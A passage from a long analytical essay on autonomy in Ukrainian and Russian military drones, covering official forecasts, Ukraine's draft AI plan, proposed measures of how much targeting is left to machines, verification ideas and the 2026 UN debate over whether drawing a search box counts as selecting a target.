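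Tsvok is cautious about autonomy. LB.ua headlined its 2026 interview with him *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* ("The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy"). Euromaidan Press reports that he has denied any Ukrainian work on fully autonomous weapons and stressed that a person makes the final decision.

But he also told Reuters that AI could eventually become faster than people, so that involving them would slow decisions down. If software proposes 30 targets a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to check each one, one operator can check only six a minute. The army would have to find four more operators, ignore most of the proposals or let some attacks go ahead unchecked. Tsvok did not propose a solution.

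The most detailed dates are in a draft plan from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, the *Operational Plan of measures for implementation in 2026–2028*, which contains twelve defence measures.

| Deadline | Defence measures in the draft |
|---|---|
| September 2026 | AI officers in the agencies that hold security and defence data |
| December 2026 | A funding programme, a "Defence AI Factory" to support companies, and units that label data |
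| December 2027 | A training programme, an ethics and law working group, a shared store of military data, and a secure code repository |
| December 2028 | Export rules, links with allied programmes, and two systems that analyse data for agencies and commanders |

None of the twelve measures sets a date for machine target selection, or even for putting computer vision on drones. The ethics and law group would only draw up recommendations, and its deadline is a year after the funding programme's, so Ukraine could fund military AI for a year before the group gives any advice.

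The draft plan could still make area search easier to develop. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War reported that Ukraine was short of investment, computing power and AI specialists, and that its efforts were fragmented. The plan tries to fix most of these problems. Labelled battlefield pictures are equally useful for training a detector whether a pilot or the drone acts on the results. A civilian ministry's plan is also unlikely to include weapons requirements, so the armed forces may have their own secret dates.

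President Volodymyr Zelenskyy dismissed Fedorov, the defence minister who had made several of these promises, in July 2026, according to RFE/RL's *Ukrainian Defense Minister Fedorov Sacked As Zelenskyy Continue Cabinet Shuffle*. Martyshchenko reports that the ministry then had no head for more than a month. Parliament approved Yevhen Khmara as Fedorov's successor on 19 August, according to China Daily's *Ukraine approves new defense minister* (2026). The ministry continued its AI work in between, announcing companies' access to its Avengers Labs training pictures on 10 August.

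### What units have received

Ukraine's defence ministry says that Ukrainian units use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, and that more than 200 companies make drones with AI. Brave1 Market, the state marketplace where units order equipment, offers 46 AI products, including modules for target recognition, image stabilisation and terminal guidance. The ministry says a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging a target.

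These totals give a module used by only one brigade the same weight as one fitted to 50,000 drones, so they don't measure how close Ukraine is to 100 percent. The number of modules delivered is a better measure. NORDA Dynamics had supplied just over 50,000 by the end of 2025, equal to about 3 percent of the 1.5 million FPV drones that Ukrainian companies built in 2024 alone. Other makers have supplied many more, but in June 2026 Reuters still described drones as "mostly flown by pilots".

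Fedorov said in RBC-Ukraine's *Drones on the battlefield should be controlled from any city* (2025) that Ukraine does not disclose how many long-range drones it produces or launches. Nobody outside the government can therefore work out what share of them has any particular software.

*AI-driven army*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes last-mile guidance as already working under jamming. AI also helps interceptor drones acquire and engage their targets, and the ministry has put it on ground robots and remote weapon stations. Drone swarms are still in pilot projects. The ministry also mentions "remotely operated autonomous weapon systems", which is a contradiction if "autonomous" means that no person is in control. The ministry seems to use the word for any weapon without a soldier beside it, a usage that CSIS found in many Ukrainian sources.

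### Interceptor drones

Fedorov announced in 2026 that a Ukrainian company had automated 95 percent of a Shahed interception, from launching the interceptor to destroying the target. According to Ukrinform's *New Ukrainian drone system automates 95% of Shahed interceptions*, an operator watches the targets move in real time, selects one and authorises the attack. The system then guides the interceptor to the target, identifies the Shahed by itself and homes in on it.

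Fedorov did not explain what the 95 percent is a share of. People still carry out at least two of the seven steps in an attack, selecting and approving, so the software does at most 71 percent of the steps. If the figure refers to time, it would fit a ten-minute interception in which the operator is busy for 30 seconds. In both cases a person selects the target, and the company could raise the figure to 99 percent without giving the drone any more authority to choose.

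The interceptor has to find the chosen Shahed again. If two are flying close together, hitting the wrong one does little harm, whereas hitting the wrong truck on a road could kill civilians. The main danger to people on the ground is falling wreckage. An operator might wait until the Shahed has passed a village before attacking, but software that only chases the target would attack as soon as it could. Fedorov said the system had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region and that Ukraine was scaling it up, but he gave no success rate.

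Officials may want more autonomy. Particle.news' *Ukraine Demonstrates AI-Assisted Interceptor Drones as Officials Signal Move Toward Full Autonomy*, a summary of other outlets' reports, describes a public demonstration in which the P1-Sun Long interceptor detected a replica Shahed and guided the attack, while operators kept the authority to strike. A representative of Brave1, the government's defence technology programme, reportedly told Kyodo News that Ukraine planned to expand fully autonomous navigation and terminal engagement by the end of 2026. "Terminal engagement" could mean just the final dive at a target that an operator has authorised, as in the demonstration.

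### The reported ban on autonomy at the final stage

Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI "during the final stage of target interception". Taken literally, this would ban terminal homing, and the ministry could hardly enforce it while offering terminal guidance modules to its own units. Tom's Hardware, which relies on New Scientist, describes a narrower ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans. That ban would allow such attacks on trucks and tanks, but it is unclear whether a drone could home in on a soldier a pilot had picked.

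The ban most plausibly allows software to carry out the final stage of an attack but not to decide on it. This would permit terminal homing, and it fits what Tsvok and the ministry say about the final decision. But neither account of the ban cites a law, an order or a date. The ban may be an internal instruction, or journalists may have described a general policy as a ban. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS described a looser position, telling GZERO Media in early 2025 that Kyiv stopped nobody from developing autonomous weapons but kept human confirmation for safety.

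The closest published text is *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law* (2026), a booklet for Ukraine's forces by the Swiss humanitarian organisation Geneva Call. The booklet gives soldiers non-binding recommendations. It defines an autonomous system as one that can detect, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Decisions to attack with such a system must remain under "meaningful human control", which covers both the selection of the target and the moment of engagement.

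Terminal homing, the most ordinary kind of automation in this war, falls outside this definition because the drone does not select the target. But it fits poorly with the booklet's checklist for all uncrewed systems, which requires the crew to identify the target again in real time during the attack and be ready to suspend it. A pilot who loses the link 500 metres from the target may be unable to do either for the last 25 seconds.

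Area search fits the booklet's recommendations much worse. The booklet recommends using autonomous systems only where the level of civilian presence is known, continuous monitoring is possible and people can intervene. It also says a system that loses communication should automatically return to base, shut down or neutralise itself. The ten quadcopters near Bakhmut would have gone against these recommendations, since reportedly nobody could call them off.

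Under a strict version of the lost-link rule, Russian jammers could stop any drone in area search just by cutting its link. Since resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons to use area search, this weakness probably explains some of the pressure to relax the rules.

The booklet says a crew may not launch until it has confirmed every point on the checklist "or a superior commander's authorisation is obtained". One point is that the operator keeps the final decision on engagement. Read literally, the wording would let a commander waive that point, although the booklet elsewhere requires meaningful human control for all autonomous functions.

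In London in June 2026, officials mentioned talks on looser rules, but Tom's Hardware does not name the officials or give any proposed wording or date. Fedorov lost his post a few weeks later, which makes the outcome of the talks harder to predict.

The ministry may already be leaving room for a change, since its August release on Avengers Labs described area search without requiring human approval.

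### Russian programmes

Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that Russia's drone forces had 101,000 personnel in early April 2026 and that Russia planned to increase this to 165,500 by the end of the year, a rise of 64 percent (hromadske, *Russia planning to expand drone forces to 165,500 by year-end*, 2026). Syrskyi was arguing that Ukraine must keep expanding its own drone units, so he had a reason to stress the threat.

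Russia's plan to add 64,500 personnel fits better with an expectation that most of its drones will still be flown by hand. If it expected most drones to work without pilots by the end of the year, it would have less reason to add so many people. Some of them could be planners, technicians or launch crews for autonomous drones, but the increase does not show that Russian drones are becoming more autonomous.

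The Institute for the Study of War wrote in June 2025 that the Kremlin had reportedly put 243 billion rubles (about $3 billion) into 407 companies specialising in aircraft production between 2023 and 2024. It said the Kremlin was also setting up a Center for AI Development to coordinate agencies, regions and businesses and to modernise government systems. The institute predicted that Russia would use the centre for military AI too.

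Another project, the "Digital Sky of Russia", would combine satellite and drone data in one network. Its developers planned to submit the proposal by 16 July 2025. As the institute describes them, these programmes provide money, data and coordination, much like Ukraine's draft plan, and none includes a target date for drones that select their own targets.

Russian developers have been more specific about the Tyuvik, a light attack drone. They first presented it in June 2024 and announced serial production in May 2025. They say that a human operator chooses the target and that the drone can then strike it without satellite navigation or contact with the pilot.

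State support has not always produced useful weapons. In late 2023 Russia's defence ministry set up a drone training and production centre at the base of a volunteer battalion in occupied Donetsk. The centre reportedly made cheap, ineffective drones that Ukraine could easily jam. The institute argues that tighter state control could also slow the volunteer groups behind much of Russia's drone development.

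The autonomy promised in these Russian announcements is less than Ukrainian investigators report finding in Russian wrecks, such as the code from Zaporizhzhia that listed types of target. In Ukraine, by contrast, Budanov has promised more autonomy than the ministry describes in the drones now in use. Ukraine has a reason to advertise its ambitions because it needs investment from its partners. But the difference between the two countries may also reflect which Russian statements Western analysts happened to notice.

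### How earlier forecasts turned out

In February 2024 Fedorov said that Ukraine would soon have an equivalent of Russia's Lancet-3 with machine vision. Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision a month later, but it was not until September 2025 that two companies announced mass production of FPV drones with terminal homing. Fedorov was right about the function, and a demonstration did come soon, but his timing was optimistic for wide use.

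Fedorov announced a carrier drone in May 2025 and said it had passed battlefield tests, but it is still unclear whether the drone or a person selects the targets.

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War expected the two armies to use AI drones first for specific tasks, such as striking armoured equipment or aircraft. It did not expect these drones to replace the mass of ordinary FPV drones in the following months. The forecast has held up well. A year later pilots still flew most drones, and the Hornet fits the prediction about specific tasks fairly well, although its best-known targets are trucks.

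In July 2025 Fedorov told RBC-Ukraine that drones would first get better at identifying and striking targets under jamming, then reach certain points without a connection, and eventually operate as swarms. Ukraine now uses drones with the first two abilities, and A1 still lists swarms as pilot projects. Fedorov also wanted operators to be able to control drones at the front from any Ukrainian city. He said full autonomy would come after that and was "probably a matter of years" away.

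It is too early to tell whether that last forecast was right for Ukraine. If CSIS is right that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat, Russia needed much less time than the forecast suggested. The V2Us without modems appeared a few months after the interview.

The Fourth Law expected drones that could work on their own by the end of 2025, but Euromaidan Press still found none in early 2026. The same article cites Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former top commander, who predicted that Ukraine must win the race for full autonomy by 2027. This is more a deadline than a forecast, and nobody can judge whether Ukraine has met it without first defining what it means to win.

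In 2024, Max Makarchuk of Brave1 forecast an 80 percent hit rate. Manufacturers have reported that rate, but the Nemesis brigade's first strikes did not match it. Forecasts about homing and navigation have generally been confirmed more often than forecasts about machines choosing targets, partly because it is easier to check whether a drone hit its target under jamming than whether a person or a machine chose that target.

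| Announcement | Date | Promised function | Delivered function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedorov on a Lancet-3 equivalent | February 2024 | Homing with machine vision | Demonstrated in March 2024; mass production announced in September 2025 |
| Tyuvik developers | May 2025 | Strikes a target that operators have determined | Serial production announced; results at the front unclear |
| Fedorov on a carrier drone | May 2025 | Finds and strikes targets up to 300 km away | Battlefield-tested, according to Fedorov; machine selection unconfirmed |
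| Fedorov on the next stages | July 2025 | Better homing, flight without a link, swarms, then full autonomy in "a matter of years" | First two in use; swarms in pilot projects |
| A1 priorities | 2026 | Networked missions with "minimal human involvement" | Last-mile guidance and AI for interceptors; a person makes the final decision |
| Budanov at the Kyiv Security Forum | April 2026 | Drones that identify targets independently, "very soon" | Recognition in use on some drones; a person selects, according to the ministry |
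| Defence ministry's 100 percent aim | 2026, no deadline | Computer vision and AI on every front-line drone | More than 70 systems in use; share of drones not published |
| Fedorov on interceptors | 2026 | Automates 95 percent of an interception | Combat-tested, according to Fedorov; an operator selects and authorises |
| Brave1 representative | 2026, for the end of the year | Wider use of autonomous navigation and terminal engagement | Demonstrated on an interceptor; scale unconfirmed |
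| Draft AI plan | Deadlines from September 2026 to December 2028 | Funding, data, staff and an ethics group | No drone function promised |

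## Measuring how much is left to the machine

Officials and manufacturers often say that a drone is autonomous, or that software does 95 percent of the work. An outsider cannot learn from either claim what the drone may attack once people can no longer stop it.

The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Lundgren and Wood object that this definition covers landmines, anti-radar missiles and missile interceptors that have existed for decades, and could even cover a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda. A United Nations expert group has agreed on a similar definition for lethal autonomous weapons and adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*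 (2026). The group's definition covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without an operator's intervention. Lundgren and Wood consider this too broad as well, because it would include an interceptor that attacks only other drones, since falling debris can kill someone.

The label "autonomous" is also a poor guide to how dangerous a weapon is. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, note that few people object to a robot that plans its own path, while an anti-personnel mine is dangerous without any AI. Software that only advises people falls outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon, but its use could greatly increase civilian deaths. Conn and her colleagues propose listing each of a weapon's autonomous capabilities with its known risks.

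In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, Scharre (2015) explains that people use "autonomy" for three independent things: how much control a person keeps, how complex the machine is, and which decision it automates. A mine and a toaster both use simple mechanical switches and work without a person once someone has set them, but they automate very different decisions. Similarly, a better detector makes a drone more complex but gives the machine no more authority if the pilot still picks every target.

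### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have tried to replace the yes-or-no label with levels. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) describes a scale by Thomas Sheridan and colleagues that runs from 1, where a person makes the whole decision, to 10, where a computer does. Engineers can give each task its own level. Carmakers use another scale, from 0 for no automation to 5 for a car that can drive itself anywhere.

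A five-level scale by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey fits weapons better. At level 1, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At level 2, software offers a list of targets and a person chooses. At level 3, software selects one target and a person must approve it. At level 4, software selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack. At level 5, software selects a target and attacks it without human involvement.

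The Azov Corps' coloured boxes are at level 2 on this scale, and the HX-2 is at level 3 if its pilot's account is right. The scale is useful for distinguishing these systems, but it puts every area search at the same level. Level 5 includes both a SMArt 155 bomblet, which scans a small patch of ground for a few seconds, and the quadcopters that reportedly attacked "everything" they found near Bakhmut.

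Outsiders also have trouble assigning a level of autonomy. In *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, Pittman (2024) reviewed existing methods and found that they all require knowing the machine's goals and mission, which an observer in the field does not know. Pittman proposes comparing the machine's observed actions with a table of what a human operator would do. The proposal is only an outline, and it would give a minimum level because a machine may have abilities it did not use. It would be especially hard to apply to a strike drone's final dive, which can look the same whether a person or the drone picked the target.

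Lundgren and Wood would stop looking for a single definition and add details to a basic one as needed. Their ten kinds of detail include which functions a weapon performs alone and whether it targets people or objects. The list doesn't include how long a weapon searches or how large an area it covers, although their framework allows additions. Most of the listed details describe the weapon's design, while search time and area can change with every mission.

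### Three measures and two conditions

A government that pays for another country's drones, for example, could ask for three figures about each kind of mission.

The first measure is the time from the last moment when someone could have stopped the attack until impact. An average for the whole flight would be misleading because it leaves out when the link was lost. Suppose a drone's link works for 54 minutes of a one-hour flight. An operator can intervene soon after each gap if the six missing minutes are split into ten short ones, but nobody can stop the attack during those minutes if they come at the end. A working link also helps only if someone is watching. An operator who checks 12 drones in turn for five seconds each sees any one of them only once a minute.

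The second figure is the area searched, in square kilometres. It should cover all the ground where the software may select a target, including any margin for navigation errors. The third is the list of target classes the drone may attack. A complete answer would also give the minimum recognition score at which the software attacks.

*Rolling text* (December 2025), a draft by the United Nations group GGE on LAWS, contains similar limits on types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. A drone that crashes into its target can attack only once, so the number of drones launched sets the maximum number of engagements. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British campaign group Article 36, also proposes legal duties to limit the time and place of an attack.

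What these figures mean depends on how many civilians are present and whether an operator can call the drone back. Civilian presence would ideally be reported as the number of people and vehicles per square kilometre, with the time of the latest observation. Two hours of searching with a reliable link may leave less to the machine than ten minutes without one. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants the United Nations text to keep both the ability to deactivate a weapon and a rule that only a human can change its targets and mission limits. Without that rule, the drone could enlarge its search area in flight, so the reported area would mean little.

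### How time and area trade off

The time and area of a search determine how much of the ground a drone is likely to see. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) traces the mathematics to a US Navy group that wanted an efficient way to find enemy submarines in the Second World War. Its classic formula for a random search is

P = 1 − exp(−w·v·t/A)

P is the probability of passing over a particular object, w the width of ground the drone sees, v its speed, t the search time and A the area of the search box. In time t the drone sweeps a strip of area w·v·t. If the strip never crossed itself, it would cover a share w·v·t/A of the box, but a random path crosses itself and covers less.

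The formula can be derived by dividing the flight into n short legs in random places. Each leg has a w·v·t/(nA) chance of passing over the object, so the chance that all n legs miss it is (1 − w·v·t/(nA))ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches exp(−w·v·t/A), so P = 1 − exp(−w·v·t/A).

Suppose, as an invented example, that a drone scans a strip 100 metres wide and flies at 60 kilometres an hour. It covers 0.1 square kilometres a minute. The table shows the resulting values of P.

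| Search time | Ground swept | 1 km² box | 4 km² box | 16 km² box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 min | 2 km² | 86% | 39% | 12% |
| 40 min | 4 km² | 98% | 63% | 22% |
| 80 min | 8 km² | Almost 100% | 86% | 39% |

A drone searching a 1-square-kilometre box for 20 minutes has an 86 percent chance of passing over a given truck, the same as a drone searching a 4-square-kilometre box for 80 minutes. The two searches are equally thorough for a commander who wants to find that truck, but the longer one covers four times as much ground and gives civilians four times as long to enter it. A state that reported only the 86 percent would hide this difference, so it has to report time and area separately.

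The formula also gives a limit that outsiders can use when the box is secret, because the drone cannot see more ground than it sweeps, however large the box is. In 80 minutes, the drone in this example sees nearly all of a 1-square-kilometre box and 6.3 square kilometres of a 16-square-kilometre box, but it cannot see more than 8 square kilometres in a box of any size. Flight time, speed and camera width therefore limit how many stationary civilian vehicles the software can mistake for targets.

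Kim, Lee and Eagle (2010), in *Approximating the Poisson Scan and (λ-σ) acoustic detection model*, point out that the formula assumes the target stays within the area being searched and the sensor detects everything inside its width and nothing outside it. Real detectors miss objects, and people do not choose search routes at random. The formula is therefore better for comparing the effects of time and area than for predicting what a particular drone will find.

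### An upper limit on wrongful attacks

A simple multiplication gives an upper limit on how often a drone in area search will attack a civilian object by mistake:

civilian objects per km² × area × share covered × chance of misrecognition

In an invented example, a box of 4 square kilometres has 0.5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, the drone covers 80 percent of the box, and the software has a 5 percent chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle for a target. On average, the box contains 0.5 × 4 = 2 civilian vehicles, and the drone sees 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 of them and mistakes 1.6 × 0.05 = 0.08 for targets. With the speed and camera width used above, covering 80 percent of the box would take about 64 minutes.

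The result is an upper limit because a drone can make only one attack. It may hit a real target before it reaches a vehicle it would misrecognise, and if it would misrecognise two vehicles, it can hit only one. The limit holds even if the software's errors are not independent, because the calculation adds averages, which doesn't require independence.

A rate of 0.08 wrongful attacks per mission would mean up to 800 over 10,000 missions. Rozouvan's source counted more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, so that number of missions is realistic. But 800 is not an estimate for the Hornet, because nobody has published the other numbers in the calculation or shown how many Hornets attack without approval.

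If 8 percent of missions ended in a wrongful attack, a unit that flew ten missions would still have a 43 percent chance of seeing none (0.92¹⁰). To estimate the error rate, outsiders therefore need totals from many units and cannot rely on commanders' impressions.

The limit depends on several assumptions:

- The number of civilian vehicles is right and stays the same during the search. If a convoy of evacuees drives in, the calculation no longer holds.
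- The 5 percent applies to each vehicle over the whole mission. A detector examines many frames, so a 5 percent chance of error in each one could add up to a much higher rate.
- Someone measured the 5 percent in similar conditions. If the software tends to confuse a particular van with an army truck, the rate will be much higher wherever that van is common.
- The drone stays inside the box.
- Only mistaken identity counts. The formula leaves out a family living next to a truck that the drone recognised correctly.

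If one of these assumptions is wrong, the true number could exceed the supposed limit, so a state that reports a low figure should also report how it obtained each input.

### Terminal homing, long flight and area search compared

The table compares the three arrangements using published figures where they exist. For terminal homing, the times are based on a speed of 20 metres a second and a link that drops at the moment of lock. CSIS found that the range for recognising and locking onto targets had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. For the long flight, the times are based on the Geran-5's reported speed of 450 kilometres an hour. The quadcopters are the ten reportedly used near Bakhmut.

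| | Terminal homing | Long flight to a chosen target | Area search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time without possible human intervention | 15 s from 300 m, 50 s from 1 km, 100 s from 2 km | 13 min for 100 km, 2 h 13 min for 1,000 km, if there is no link | Several seconds of scanning for SMArt 155; over 2 h of circling for the Harpy; about 10 min plus an unknown search time for the quadcopters |
| Area searched | None, apart from finding the same object again | None with coordinates; ground near the last known position with a pictured object | About 0.03 km² for each SMArt bomblet; not public for the quadcopters |
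| Target classes allowed | None; the pilot picks one object | None; people pick one point or object | Armoured vehicles for SMArt; chosen radar types for the Harpy; "everything" for the quadcopters |
| Civilian presence | The pilot can look just before lock | Planners have to predict it minutes or hours ahead | People estimate it before launch; no published figure for the quadcopters |
| Ability to call the drone back | While the link works | Only if the drone carries a working link | None for SMArt or, reportedly, the quadcopters |

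A SMArt bomblet leaves part of the targeting decision to a machine because it searches for and selects its own target. A Geran-5 on a two-hour flight to fixed coordinates doesn't select its target, although the human decision can be out of date by the time it arrives. Because the Geran-5 spends far longer without possible intervention than the bomblet, ranking the arrangements by that time alone would put them in the wrong order.

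The Hornet is hard to place in any column because nobody outside the units and the company has established what it does after losing its link. Its search area and permitted target classes are also unpublished. Rozouvan's source gave its range as more than 200 kilometres, which is about two hours of flight at its reported cruising speed. If the link failed soon after launch, nobody could intervene for most of that time.

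A Russian security source quoted by the state news agency Tass said most Ukrainian drones striking inside Russia fly pre-programmed routes, while people still actively control some of those sent against high-value targets. If this is right, most of these drones belong in the long-flight column. The account makes the drones sound less advanced than many Russian warnings do, so propaganda is a less obvious explanation for it.

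### Small boxes, broad classes and single scores

A small search box can be much more dangerous than a large one, as two invented missions illustrate. Both use the same drone, which sweeps 0.1 square kilometres a minute for an hour and misidentifies 5 percent of civilian vehicles.

| | Part of a town | Emptied farmland |
|---|---|---|
| Search box | 0.5 km² | 20 km² |
| Civilian vehicles per km² | 40 | 0.01 |
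| Civilian vehicles in the box, on average | 20 | 0.2 |
| Share covered | Almost 100% | 26% |
| Upper limit on wrongful attacks per mission | 1.0 | 0.0026 |

The town box is forty times smaller, but its upper limit is almost 400 times higher. A limit of 1.0 is not reassuring, because a drone can make only one attack. A state that reported only box sizes could appear cautious while sending drones into towns.

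Counting target classes can be just as misleading. A list of three tank models has three classes but is far narrower than the single class "vehicle". The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, from objects that are military only through their use, purpose or location. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers and a protected object an hour later, although it looks the same to a camera. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. Earlier United Nations drafts included this restriction, but the 2026 draft omits it.

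A better measure of a class's breadth is how many civilian objects fit it. A state could run its software on footage of 1,000 civilian vehicles near the front and report how many the software would have attacked. If it would have attacked 50, the test would also give the 5 percent needed for the upper limit. In a similar test for the class "person", software that targets anyone it recognises as a person would target nearly every civilian.

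If the measures are combined into one index, the ranking of missions depends on weights that someone has to choose. Pittman describes a 2015 method by Hrabia and colleagues that calculates a single autonomy score from six dimensions, including planning and learning. Suppose an index for drones gives 1 to 5 points each for time, area and breadth of class. A ten-minute search for any person in half a square kilometre of a town gets 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 points. A one-hour search for tanks in 20 square kilometres of farmland gets 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, and so appears to leave slightly more to the machine. If the class counts double, the town mission gets 12 points and the farmland mission 9. With either weighting, the total doesn't show that one drone was looking for people in a town.

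Adding points also lets a low figure offset a high one, even though a short search doesn't help software tell a soldier from a civilian. The formula for wrongful attacks avoids this by multiplying, but its result is zero wherever there are no civilians, even if the drone attacks every wounded soldier it finds. The measures are therefore most useful as a short list, presented with the two conditions.

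States may find it easier to report such a list than to agree on limits. SIPRI (2024), a peace research institute in Stockholm, ran an exercise with invented scenarios. Participants shared basic assumptions about following the law but disagreed notably about limits on target types and on the environments where armies may use autonomous weapons. A reporting rule could leave those limits open and still show which states use broad target classes near civilians.

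### What outsiders can check

Arms inspectors have usually been able to measure something physical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, under which inspectors used neutron measurements to tell missile types apart. The paper finds no equivalent for detecting harmful behaviour by an AI system in advance. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) says there is no accepted benchmark for calling a weapon fully autonomous.

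Outsiders can check some of the proposed measures physically, however. A drone's battery or fuel tank limits how long it can fly, and its flight time, speed and camera limit how much ground it can see. But a drone that can fly for two hours may be allowed to search for only five minutes. A missing antenna shows that nobody could call the drone back by radio. Satellite pictures and local officials can help establish how many civilians were in an area. The target classes are much harder to check because they are in the software.

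Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously. Armies would be unlikely to let inspectors read the control software, and could quickly load a different version after an inspection. *Working Paper #2* (2018) from ICRAC, a group that campaigns for robot arms control, reaches the same conclusion. Altmann helped develop the group's proposal, so the two sources are not independent.

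The proposal is to check human control after an attack. The army would record what the operator saw and did, keep the recording, and compute a hash from it. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the recording. An international organisation would collect only the codes. Months later, when the recording no longer had military value, inspectors could ask for it and compute the code again. A matching code would show that nobody had changed the recording since the attack.

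For weapons that destroy themselves, Altmann suggests sending the onboard data to the control station just before the attack. In Ukraine, jamming would often prevent this. The station could still record the pilot picking the target in terminal homing, before the link failed, but there is no such human choice to record when a drone searches an area without a link.

The same method could cover the search limits. Before launch, an army could compute a code from a file listing the search box, time limit and target classes, and deposit the code with the organisation. The army could not then redraw the box after a drone hit a bus. The delay would also matter to the army, because an enemy who knew the current target classes could build better decoys, and one who knew the box could avoid it.

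A matching code would prove what the army had written down, but not that the drone followed it. Inspectors could compare the file with where drones came down. A crater 2 kilometres outside the box would suggest a navigation error, a software fault or a false file. A crater inside the box would not confirm the target classes unless the wreckage clearly showed what the drone had hit and someone could recover the drone's code.

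## Does drawing a search box count as selecting the target?

A file that lists the search box, time limit and target classes would record what people decided before an area search. A commander could cite it as proof that a person selected the target. A critic could reply that the file does not list the particular truck the drone hit. They would agree about the facts but disagree about whether setting the limits of a search counts as "selecting" a target.

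### Three definitions

Drawing a search box is not selecting the target under the definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The paper defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after someone activates it. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect a match for a general profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The people who use it "do not choose, and likely will not know" which person or object will trigger the strike. Terminal homing falls outside the definition because the drone only locks onto a target that people have already defined.

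US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, leaves more room for argument. It has a category of semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Six tanks found by a scout are clearly a specific group. "All tanks in this valley" is harder to classify, because the operator has named the group without seeing any of the tanks. But if naming a type of target and a place were enough, almost every area search would be semi-autonomous, and the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon would cover very little. So the group probably has to consist of particular objects the operator has picked.

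In December 2025, a draft from the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in Geneva stated that a weapon can still be autonomous if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports that a later draft added an exception for attacks in which the people responsible determine "the specific target or group of targets". Delegates then discussed how specific the group had to be. A United Nations transcript shows that Nigeria supported adding "specific" before "group of targets" as well.

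Shortly before the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, the chair put an interpretation on record. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, a specific group of objects is one that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. A weapon still counts as autonomous if they give it only a class of objects and it determines which ones to attack. On this reading, drawing a search box counts as selecting the target only if people have already identified the group inside it.

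The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 states accepted the text. It is not a treaty, and states can still interpret it differently. Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates no new legal obligations and does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised. Türkiye mentioned navigation and self-protection, but a search box is also a mission parameter. A government could therefore accept that the drone selects the target and still argue that authorising the box is enough human control.

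The chair said the definition depends on what a weapon can do, but the exception for specific groups depends on what people decide in a particular attack. A quadcopter that can search for any howitzer might therefore count as an autonomous weapon even when its crew sends it against four howitzers they have already found.

### What states agreed on 21 November 2026

The report went to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which these talks take place. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, describes an overwhelming majority in favour of negotiating a binding treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate it within a year.

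The convention works by consensus, and an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections. Early on 21 November, the states settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding, and any one of them can still block the result. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the same outcome more hopefully, which is also fair because the states did agree to work on rules.

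Russia opposes a new binding treaty and argues that existing law is enough. The United States has also resisted binding rules. Ukraine's official position is that a person makes the final decision to strike, and its reported ban on AI in the final stage of attacks is consistent with that. But this position leaves open whether a commander who draws a search box has already made the final decision.

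Existing law is fairly strict on this point. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that contains most of the rules on choosing targets. These rules already apply to any drone that searches an area, whatever the outcome of the talks in Geneva.

### The case for yes

An officer who draws a search box chooses the place, the time and the kind of enemy, just as a commander does when he orders artillery fire on a wood full of enemy infantry. The commander does not know which soldier a fragment will hit, but nobody would conclude that the shell selected that soldier, and the commander answers for the result.

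The drone may even be more selective than the shell. If a military truck is parked 30 metres from two civilian cars, a salvo of unguided shells endangers all three vehicles, while a drone that recognises the truck correctly mainly endangers the truck.

Military practice also partly supports this argument. Sari describes target selection in NATO as a series of choices. Political leaders approve kinds of target, staff officers list candidates, commanders set priorities, and the crew confirms the target just before the attack. Choosing a class of target and a search area is part of this process, so Sari argues that even an autonomous weapon never does all of the selecting.

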